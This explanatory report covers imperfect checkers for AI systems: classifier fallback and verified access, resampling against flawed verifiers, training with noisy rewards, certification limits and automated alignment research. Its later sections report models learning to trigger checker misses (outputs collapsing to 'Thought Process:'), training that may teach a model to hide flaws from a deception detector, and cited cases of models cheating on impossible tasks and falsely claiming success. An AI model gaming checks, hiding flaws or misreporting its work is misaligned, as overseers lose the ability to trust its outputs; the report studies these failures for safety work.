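Developers who build products on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback to another model themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that without this setting a blocked request returns only a refusal. They also describe a discount on switching models. Having a new model read the conversation so far normally costs 1.25 to 2 times the usual input price, but after a block it costs a tenth of the usual input price. In the anonymous exam test, which ran through Anthropic's programming tool, a block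 appeared as an error message with no fallback answer. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents.

### Checking the user as well as the request

For dual-use requests, the most useful evidence is often who is asking. Verified and unverified users have different base rates of misuse, so the same request can justify an alarm in one group and not in the other.

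Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about breaking into networks is an attacker, but only one in 100,000 verified security professionals who ask is. Attackers are 50 times as likely as honest users to send a certain request, and the developer blocks anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

| Group | Chance of harm before reading the request | After reading it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
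| General public | 0.1% | 4.8% | Block |
| Verified professionals | 0.001% | 0.05% | Allow |

One threshold thus gives different verdicts on the same words, without making the developer any more tolerant of risk.

Anthropic releases the same model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos, with some safeguards removed, for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Life science organisations can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. A similar program for cybersecurity already offers Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos 5.1 to it. These programs matter most to professional biologists, because even after the August update, Fable 5 sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design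 to a weaker model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a comparable program, which gives vetted life science customers a less restricted version of the model.

Verification can also make both kinds of error. If it wrongly accepts an attacker, he gets the model without the safeguards that would have stopped him, and all his later requests are treated as trusted. Attackers also have more reason than anyone to apply, or to steal a verified user's account, so the share of attackers among verified users may be higher than their professions suggest. If verification wrongly rejects honest people, they remain subject to the general public's wide safety margin. Independent researchers and small laboratories are probably most at risk of this, because they have fewer credentials. As verified professionals leave the general group, a larger share of the remaining dual-use requests will come from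 attackers, which gives the developer a reason to widen the margin further for everyone else.

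## What happens when an AI system generates or learns against an imperfect checker

An attacker who tries one phrasing after another is searching for one that a filter misses. An AI system that generates candidate proofs or programs until one passes a check does much the same thing, although nobody wants it to. Generating another candidate often takes little compute, so rejecting a sound candidate matters less than passing a flawed one.

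### Why misses matter more when candidates are cheap

Suppose an AI model generates 100,000 candidate solutions, of which 1 in 1,000 is good. The owner can choose between two checkers:

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (good candidates rejected) | 10% | 90% |
| Misses (flawed candidates passed) | 1% | 0.001% |
| Good candidates accepted | 90 | 10 |
| Flawed candidates accepted | 999 | 1 |
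| Share of accepted work that is flawed | 92% | 9% |
| Candidates generated per good one accepted | 1,111 | 10,000 |

Youden's index is much higher for the lenient checker (0.89) than for the strict one (0.10). But the lenient checker passes eleven flawed solutions for every good one, and generating more candidates won't help because that ratio stays the same. With the strict checker, generating nine times as many candidates makes up for the false alarms.

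If a checker has false-alarm rate *f* and miss rate *m*, then by Bayes' rule the odds that an accepted candidate is good are the odds before the check times (1 − *f*)/*m*, regardless of the number of candidates. Eliminating the lenient checker's false alarms would lower the flawed share of accepted work only from 91.7% to 90.9%, while cutting its misses by a factor of 1,000 would lower it to about 1%.

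Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a 2022 online discussion that rejecting good alignment proposals would matter much less if people could avoid accepting bad ones, because more computing could produce more proposals. Alignment proposals are plans for making AI systems do what people intend. Leike thought it unlikely that people could judge them that well unaided, and whether they can do so with AI assistance is still disputed.

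The argument assumes that false alarms affect good candidates roughly at random. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that probably violates this assumption. In a small test, it rejected all 10 invalid proofs, while a simpler AI checker caught 8. But it also failed to verify 3 valid proofs, because the underlying model lacked knowledge of some conventions in specialised fields. If every good proof in a field uses those conventions, the checker may reject them all, however many the owner generates.

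A very low miss rate is also hard to establish. A checker that catches all ten invalid proofs in a test could still have a miss rate of up to 26%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.001% requires testing about 300,000 flawed cases without a miss.

### Generating until something passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much repeated attempts can improve a weak model's results. AI models wrote short programs for two collections of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, usually making at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Each collection's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests served as the reference standard. A wrong program that passes the original tests is a false positive in the paper's terms but a miss in this report's.

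Programs that passed the checker were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them, which limits how much resampling can help. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, generating more can't raise its accuracy above 80%, so it can't match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computing power.

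Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty from 0 to 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though computing was free. When the penalty was greater than the value of a correct program, the best number could be zero.

More attempts can do harm because tasks differ in difficulty. Take 50 easy tasks, on which half of the candidates are good, and 50 hard ones, on which 1 in 1,000 is. The owner uses the lenient checker from above and stops working on a task as soon as a candidate passes:

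| Attempts allowed per task | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 0.7 | 21.8 |
| 7 | 49.0 | 3.9 | 45.1 |
| 100 | 52.2 | 31.1 | 21.1 |
| Unlimited | 53.6 | 46.4 | 7.2 |

After seven attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks. Further attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones, where a candidate that passes the checker is usually wrong.

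The 2024 experiments used models that are now old, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to newer models too. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work by Dorner and colleagues, who found that the ceiling's height depends on the checker's ROC curve where misses are close to zero, and that measurements with few attempts can't predict it. Flawed candidates that look exactly like good ones limit resampling, just as they limit repeated voting. If 1 flawed candidate in 10,000 is of this kind and 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, at least 9% of accepted work will be flawed at any threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* adds that the result depends on the generator's coverage, which is roughly how well its candidates cover the good answers.

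The checker's error rates can also change with the generator. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but they seem harder to spot. The verifier also wrongly rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A checker tested on easy problems and a weak model may therefore do much worse on the problems its owner needs it for.

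### One-sided verification

In research mathematics, a good candidate may be too rare or too expensive to throw away. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines one-sided verification for this situation. The goal is a verifier that rejects as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small share *τ* of the valid ones. Liu treats "valid" as positive, so the notes call the first quantity the true negative rate and the second the false negative rate. In the terms used here, the goal is

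maximise sensitivity, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ *τ*

This is Neyman and Pearson's approach. A human expert reviews every solution that passes, so a miss takes some of the expert's time, while a false alarm may discard the only proof anyone has found. That is why the case for the strict checker, which raised false alarms on 90% of the good candidates, doesn't apply here.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the expert's workload. If *b* is the share of candidates that are invalid, then

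reviews per valid solution kept = 1 + *bm* / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

For the two checkers above, this gives 12.1 reviews per discovery with the lenient one and 1.1 with the strict one. The strict checker saves experts a lot of time, but it discards 90 of the 100 good solutions. That loss is acceptable if generating another million candidates takes very little computing. If the 100,000 candidates took months of computing, the owner would probably prefer the lenient checker.

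Nie and colleagues built a verifier for this purpose, OSVerify. It relies on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, splits those again, and looks for possible errors in the whole text and in every part. It should suspect too much rather than too little.
2. Another model call examines each suspected error separately, with the full solution at hand, and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious.
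3. After repeating this judgement several times, the system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold.

The second step has to be very reliable, because each suspicion is another chance of a false alarm. If there are 30 suspicions about a valid solution and the model has a 0.2% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the solution has a 5.8% chance of being rejected.

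The researchers tested OSVerify on mathematical solutions whose validity was known. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. The table gives sensitivity with false alarms capped at 5%:

| Method, all with the model gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
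| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second step | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that only a checker that passes everything could meet the cap. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping. On average across the tests, experts would have to review 46% fewer invalid solutions with OSVerify than with voting, and 57% fewer with the trained version.

The cap on false alarms is less certain than the table suggests. The three collections contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions, so a measured false-alarm rate below 5% means at most two false alarms in any collection. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 12%. The researchers also set aside the problem of choosing the threshold in advance, which a user with new problems would have to solve.

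According to Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, the tool also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of checking by three other AI systems had found nothing wrong. It also found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints released by OpenAI, though the main conclusions survived revision. These cases show that OSVerify can catch real errors, but they don't establish its false-alarm rate, because Liu doesn't count the suspicions that experts dismissed.

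Misses do more damage when an AI system builds on its own accepted work without an expert reviewing it first. Liu describes Danus, a group of AI agents that proves small facts, has a verifier check each one, and uses the accepted facts in later proofs. In one project it accumulated 3,157 facts, and the main theorem needed 499 of them. If each of those 499 independently had a 0.1% chance of being false, the theorem would have a 39% chance of depending on at least one false fact. Danus records which facts depend on which, so it can withdraw a false fact and everything built on it, but only after the error is found.

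### Rewarding a model for passing

Developers also use checkers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward, typically 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. The checker's errors therefore affect the model's later behavior as well as the answers being checked.

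Gupta and Joshi's survey shows how large those errors can be (translated into the terms used here):

| Checker | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare general-science answers with a reference | not given | 42–65% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak AI judge applying a list of criteria to medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak AI judge applying a list of criteria to science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |
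| Llama-3-70B as judge, given a single symbol or stock phrase as the answer | 80.6% | not applicable |
| GPT-4o as judge, given the same | 14.6% | not applicable |

Small choices in setting up a checker also affect its error rate. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers wrongly rejected between 5% and 46% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Other figures in the survey are easy to mistake for error rates. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that are rejected. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests. This figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary wrong solution passes.

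### When random errors only slow learning

Suppose the checker's errors are random and their rates depend only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate, and a wrong one earns *m*, the miss rate. The difference, 1 − *f* − *m*, is Youden's index. If it is positive, the model learns in the right direction but more slowly than it would without errors. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. False alarms and misses count equally here, unlike in the selection of easily generated candidates. In one experiment on writing code, though, misses did slightly more damage. With the index at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 without errors.

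Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model, on 374 programming problems from MBPP, with three tests per problem and 16 answers per group. They corrupted the test results during training and measured the model's progress on 90 other problems with correct tests. In the main experiment, they flipped every result in a group with probability *p*, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. The rates of misses and false alarms were therefore both *p*.

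| Checker during training | Best score on the other problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 |
| Correct tests | 0.900 |
| Whole group flipped 20% of the time | 0.896 |
| Whole group flipped 30% of the time | 0.880 |
| Whole group flipped 40% of the time | 0.817 |
| Whole group flipped 50% of the time | 0.599 |
| Each test result flipped separately 10% of the time | 0.854 |
| AI judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
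| AI judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |

Flipping a whole group reverses the direction of learning for that group but keeps the contrast between its answers. If a fifth of the groups push the model the wrong way and four-fifths push it the right way, the right way wins. Flipping single results does more damage at a lower rate, probably because it scrambles the order of the answers within a group. (At 50% the model still improved, partly because the researchers left in place a penalty for answers without properly formatted code.)

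The paper's title is broader than its results. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the true loss at 20% flips could be nearly 3 points, that they repeated only some of the experiments, and that 90 problems is a small number. They also redrew the errors each time the model saw a problem, so the model never faced a checker that made the same mistake every time. The AI judges were more realistic in this respect. Both accepted over 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's accepted results were wrong. When the model trained with that judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real performance fell.

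Gupta and Joshi credit Plesner and colleagues with the advice to prioritize precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct). But Plesner and colleagues say their results establish no general preference between the two errors. They varied misses and false alarms separately, but each error again affected a whole group of answers at once, so misses made every answer in the group pass and false alarms made every answer fail. In both cases all the answers earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from them, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two errors.

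### When the model learns to trigger the misses

A systematic error depends on something in the answer, such as a word or a format. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems, and its checker is perfect except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 1 answer in 1,000 before training, the checker's miss rate at that point is only 0.1%. But answers with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, and other answers earn 0.3 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. Eventually every answer may contain it, and the checker then passes every wrong answer.

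Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of a flawed checker by training models on arithmetic problems, in experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. A model trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker systematically missed errors in answers containing the word "python", the model solved only 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned too little extra reward. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model used it at the start of training.

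Models also learn to use triggers that nobody planted. One AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase about reasoning. After a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A systematic miss does less harm if the model can't learn to trigger it. In one experiment, weak MBPP tests raised training rewards by about 8 points without changing the model's real accuracy, and the misses did not become more common over 800 training steps. Systematic false alarms can also change a model's behaviour, but often only superficially. For example, a model trained with a checker that rejected English answers learned to answer in Chinese. But if the false alarms cover a whole subject, the model can't avoid them and stops improving in that subject.

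Average error rates are therefore not enough to predict what training will do. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. Repairing a checker after training has exposed its misses helps, but others tend to remain. Researchers retrained one AI judge on the triggers that had fooled it, which prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search still found triggers that got past the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. In Egashira's experiments, using an accurate checker instead of the faulty one at every tenth step kept models from getting stuck, but preventing a collapse took an accurate check at every second step.

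The evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. Other models may find triggers more or less easily. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, mostly did not exploit a faulty checker in one experiment, but collapsed under random errors that a Qwen model had tolerated.

### Validating a finished model or training against the detector

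Some checkers look for a flaw in the model itself, such as a hidden tendency to deceive its users. A developer can use such a detector during training, by rewarding the model for passing, or only to validate the finished model. The detector can be much less useful in training than in validation.

Suppose that 90% of the training methods a developer might try produce a flawed model. Her detector catches 90% of flawed models and passes 90% of flawless ones. If she tries 100 methods, 9 of the 10 flawless models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 flawed ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being flawed, down from 90% before the check. On average, she has to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

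If the developer instead trains each model until it passes, all of them will pass. Some may pass because training removed the flaw, and others because training taught them to hide it. If training only hides flaws, 90% of the passing models are still flawed. For training against the detector to give a better result than validation, it must remove the flaw from more than 44% of the flawed models. The developer can't tell how often that happened, because the detector now passes every model. To find out, she would need a second detector that she had kept out of training.

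Training can defeat a checker without improving the answers, as it did with the models that learned to write "Thought Process:". But that checker judged answers, and its weakness was crude. It is an open question how often training would hide a deeper flaw instead of removing it, and this probably depends on the detector and the flaw.

Validation has a weakness of its own, because the methods may all fail together. The 50% assumes that each new method has its own 10% chance of producing a flawless model. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that none of the methods works, perhaps because they share a mistaken idea, and an even chance that one in five does. The average is still 10%, but now it matters how many models failed before one passed:

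| When a model passes | Chance that it is flawed, methods independent | Chance that it is flawed, methods may fail together |
|---|---|---|
| On the first try | 50% | 50% |
| After ten failures | 50% | 81% |

Ten failures in a row suggest that none of the developer's methods works. If so, any model that passes still has a flaw that the detector missed. She should therefore report how many models she tried along with the one that passed. If she uses what the detector flagged to redesign her method after each failure, she is gradually training against the detector by hand.

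## Can anyone certify that an AI system has no serious flaw?

A developer whose model has passed every test may still want to certify that it has no serious flaw. Her checker would have to catch almost every serious flaw and also pass sound models, or it would be no more useful than a rule that rejects every model. Researchers disagree about how close people can get to building such a checker with AI's help. Much of the disagreement is about whether checking work is easier than producing it.

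### Confirming one flaw and ruling out all of them

The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* starts with NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Guessing a password is hard, for example, but checking a guess is easy. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. The post objects that NP contains only problems with easily checked solutions, so this belief is little evidence about checking in general. Checking can be the harder task, since anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

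Several commenters found this comparison unfair because it sets writing one program against checking all programs. One offered a better example. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but someone given only the product would, as far as anyone knows, have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. However, whoever made the number could make checking easy by also handing over the two primes.

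Optimists rely on this kind of help. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. If the reader can't follow the explanation, the reporter can demonstrate the hole by exploiting it. Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people can't reliably find every subtle bug in AI-written code, but can much more easily judge whether a bug that another model points out is real.

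The optimists add that someone who delegates work doesn't have to judge borderline cases. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, they can send back any program that isn't obviously sound. The optimists also argue that useful delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. A sceptic remarked that nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing an error meant death. An optimist replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either.

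Sceptics see a problem once an AI stops reporting flaws, because confirming that there are none means ruling out every possible one. A commenter describes a loop in which an AI points out a problem, people fix it, and the AI looks again. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which the AI can recognise 98, and each round finds half of the recognisable flaws that remain. After ten rounds, probably none of the 98 is left and the AI reports nothing, just as it would if the other two flaws didn't exist.

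Sending work back doesn't help against a maker who searches for work that looks obviously sound but isn't. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces the dispute to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's apparent view that checking is generally easy. In the discussion of it, a commenter argues that most properties of a system could be easy to check without making delegation safe. If people's survival depends on just one property that is hard to check, they can't safely hand over the work of aligning that system.

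Both sides can be right because they are discussing different uses. A company that outsources a website can tolerate a bug that surfaces next month, so a good chance of catching each bug is enough. But a certificate for a system that could do irreversible harm has to cover the two flaws that the AI couldn't recognise.

### Which observations would count

An optimist in the discussion asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it. A sceptic replied that people would mostly fail to notice such vulnerabilities, so not having seen any is at most very weak evidence that they are rare. Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that such vulnerabilities are common, and that people would have had a 10% chance of noticing one by now if they were. Having noticed none then lowers the 50% only to 47%.

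The optimist answered that people could look for milder cases, which they would notice. They can count how many flaws take one, ten or 100 hours to confirm, and how often only an expert can confirm them. If many flaws take 100 hours, some probably take longer than any reviewer has. People can also try to construct flaws that are hard to confirm. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The optimist had looked at some entries and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

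The sceptic suggested jury trials as counterevidence. Juries are unreliable, which might mean that people often can't tell which lawyer has found the real error in the other's argument. But another commenter noted that jurors may also misunderstand or ignore the rules, so their mistakes can't be attributed to the difficulty of checking alone.

The reports on curl fit both positions. The maintainers confirmed a serious flaw within hours when the report included everything needed to reproduce it, but an AI scan that found no memory-safety vulnerabilities had missed at least one. In a better test, a skilled team would hide flaws in real work, an AI critic would search for them, and people would judge the critic's reports. Any flaws the critic missed would show that a system can have flaws even when the critic reports none. It would be worse for the optimists if people rejected correct reports,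 because their case depends on people being able to confirm them.

### Rejecting good methods to avoid accepting bad ones

A flawed alignment method that looks sound could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. If evaluators reject a sound method, they lose a good idea and some time. Some alignment researchers therefore argue that evaluators should prefer rejecting good methods to accepting bad ones and rely on as few uncertain assumptions as possible.

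Taken to its limit, this argument implies that nobody should build powerful AI. In most fields that would be the right conclusion, since no regulator would license a reactor whose chance of catastrophic failure nobody could measure. The usual objection is that careless developers may go ahead if careful ones wait.

A threshold set by weighing the harm of each kind of error can also account for the risk of waiting. Suppose that using a flawed method causes a catastrophe and using a sound one prevents it. If a developer rejects the method, there is a 5% chance that somebody less careful causes the same catastrophe while she looks for a better method. If she cares only about avoiding the catastrophe, she should accept any method with less than a 5% chance of being flawed. If the risk of waiting is only 0.1%, her threshold drops to 0.1%. If developers agreed to wait for one another, the risk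 of waiting would fall, and each of them should then use a lower threshold.

A developer who wants to go ahead also has a reason to bias this calculation by exaggerating how dangerous her rivals are, because that raises the threshold and makes her own method acceptable. Leike points out that more computing can replace wrongly rejected proposals. This reduces what developers lose by being cautious, but only if the replacements arrive before the rivals do.

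The threshold is useful only if evaluators can estimate how likely a method is to be flawed. Making this estimate may be the hardest part, especially if AI systems produce most of the evidence.

### Errors that human judges systematically miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to judge whether the next generation is safe. The paper argues that this plan could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

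Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test result implies. Nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do great harm and see what happens, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system.

Training agents on human approval leaves errors that are harder to catch. Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains ten errors that reviewers would notice and ten that they wouldn't. Training removes nine of the first ten and none of the others. The number of errors falls from 20 to 11, but the share that reviewers catch falls from 50% to 9%. Although the papers are better, a clean review is now weaker evidence that they have no errors.

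Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might not think to check file names. Agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, so reviewers may have to hurry.

Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of secretly scheming, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study was certain to do so if the model is safe and had a one-in-three chance of doing so if it is scheming. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, and so would be reassuring either way, the chance falls only to about 1 in 11. An eleventh study based on the same theory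 would hardly change it.

Errors like this are a problem for the optimists in the earlier discussion, because they can be harder to demonstrate than a security hole, which is in a particular place. An assessment that counts ten related studies as independent may contain no false statement for a critic to point to, and whether the studies share a doubtful assumption is itself a matter of judgement.

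Scientists have usually corrected their errors by testing their ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. They acknowledge that researchers can still test their methods safely on weaker models, where misbehaviour is often easy to catch. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to more capable systems.

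The paper's argument is stronger than its evidence. It cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Researchers caught this behaviour, so the figures don't measure how many errors escape human review. To measure that, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are hard for novices but easy for experts, who can supply the right answers. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them with AI help.

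Developers could try two ways of training agents to perform better on these tasks. They could train the agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but to know whether it had, they would need some way of checking the agents' work on the hard tasks. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, as in a debate between two AI systems. Some of these would still be difficult, and no current method combines the smaller judgements well when their errors are related.

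### A proof that no certificate is possible?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, presents the limits of checking as a mathematical trilemma. No procedure for certifying AI systems, the paper claims, can be sound (no misses), complete (no false alarms) and tractable, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. (Agarwal calls a miss a false positive.)

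The proof consists of two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem. Deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Agarwal acknowledges. For ordinary neural networks, the argument relies on an earlier proof that checking even simple properties exactly is among the hardest problems in NP. If solving such problems is harder than checking their solutions, as most computer scientists believe, no procedure can check these properties exactly and quickly for every network.

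Like Rice's theorem, this limits only procedures that must work in every case, and a developer can choose to build a network that is easy to check.

The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A tractable procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, and for any such set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that behave identically on all of them. A sound procedure can't accept the misaligned system, so it must reject the aligned one too.

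This argument assumes that the checker only tries inputs and observes the outputs. But the checker has the whole system under Agarwal's definition, and it can read the system's parameters or code to draw conclusions about inputs it never tried. Range analysis did this when it showed that √(*x* × *x*) does not fail for any *x* between −5 and 5.

The paper's own example shows how much depends on this assumption. A system outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical outputs on any set of inputs that avoids the gap between them. But a checker that can read θ can tell immediately whether the system is aligned, and one that can't could try the input 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this one test correctly classifies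 every system except those with θ exactly 0.05.

The trilemma holds without the second theorem, because the first already rules out all three properties together. The second is still a fair warning about testing a system only from the outside. If a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a tester might have to try up to 10²⁰ sequences, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion per second.

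Agarwal also describes the options open to a developer who gives up one of the properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete for small networks but can take impractically long on large ones. Statistical tests are fast but allow some misses. The most promising option is often to certify behaviour only on a limited range of inputs, called a bounded domain. A method can then cover every input in the range without trying each one, and it can be sound and fast if some false alarms are acceptable.

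In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give outputs of at least 0.5 throughout a square region, then applied a form of range analysis. The method certified up to 49% of the region but failed at 64% and above. This result is a poor illustration of the theorem about untested inputs, because range analysis covers all inputs in a region at once. The failures could be false alarms from ranges that were too wide, like the one for √(*x* × *x*), or correct alarms, since the network was only 95% accurate and may have broken the rule somewhere.

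A system certified for a bounded domain may still meet inputs outside it. Agarwal is therefore right, whatever one thinks of the proofs, that anyone who claims a system is safe should specify which of the three properties they gave up, what the guarantee covers and what it leaves out.

### Small risks in a long series of changes

A certificate applies to the system as it was when someone checked it, and developers keep changing AI systems. Suppose that 10% of proposed changes are flawed and a checker misses 1% of those. Each proposal then has a 0.1% chance of introducing an undetected flaw. Over 1,000 proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is

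1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring the 63% chance down to 5%, the checker's miss rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low takes about 6,000 flawed test changes without a miss. The 63% assumes that misses are independent. If they cluster, a series with no misses is more likely, but several flaws may enter together. If the system helps check its own later changes, one accepted flaw could also raise the miss rate from then on.

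Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies an AI system that proposes one change to itself after another. A gate accepts or rejects each change. Scrivens asks whether the expected number of accepted unsafe changes can stay finite while the number of accepted safe ones grows without limit.

For the total to stay finite, the miss rate must keep falling towards zero. If the evidence from safe and unsafe changes overlaps everywhere, the gate must reject more and more safe changes too. Scrivens proves that if the miss rate at step *n* falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᵖ, with *p* greater than 1, the expected number of accepted safe changes is also finite, so the gate eventually stops nearly all improvement. Scrivens acknowledges that this result doesn't apply to some miss rates that fall more slowly, but a related limit still applies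 to them for any fixed number of steps.

That limit is easy to calculate for bell curves. Over a million steps with miss rates that add up to 1, the best policy is a miss rate of one in a million at every step. How many safe changes the gate can then accept depends on the evidence. (Scrivens gives the first figure, and the same formula gives the others.)

| Distance between the two bell curves | Safe changes accepted per million |
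|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,950 |
| 4 | about 226,000 |

Better evidence therefore makes a large difference, and so does the base rate, the share of proposals that are unsafe. This calculation ignores the base rate because it adds up the miss rates as if every proposal were unsafe. If only 10% are unsafe, a gate with a miss rate of one in 100,000 would let through, on average, one unsafe change per million proposals. With the curves 1 apart, it could then accept about 490 of the 900,000 safe changes, which is still very few.

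Scrivens contrasts these gates, called classifiers, with verifiers, which accept only changes they can prove safe. The example starts from a system already shown to be safe with a margin *m*. If a change of size 1 in the parameters shifts the system's behaviour by at most *L*, any version within a distance of *m*/*L* from the starting point is also safe. The verifier accepts exactly these versions, so it has no misses. If half the proposed safe changes fall within that distance, it accepts 500,000 of every million safe changes.

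But this verifier is also a classifier, because it computes a score, the distance from the starting point, and applies a threshold. The limit doesn't apply to it because all versions near the starting point are safe, so the evidence for safe and unsafe versions no longer overlaps everywhere. The limit also wouldn't apply to a classifier that used the same distance, so the result depends on the evidence and not on whether the gate is called a verifier or a classifier.

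The verified region also limits how far the system can change. The system can accept infinitely many changes, each of which Scrivens counts as useful, but it stays close to where it started. Before it can go further, someone has to prove that a new starting point is safe, with a new margin.

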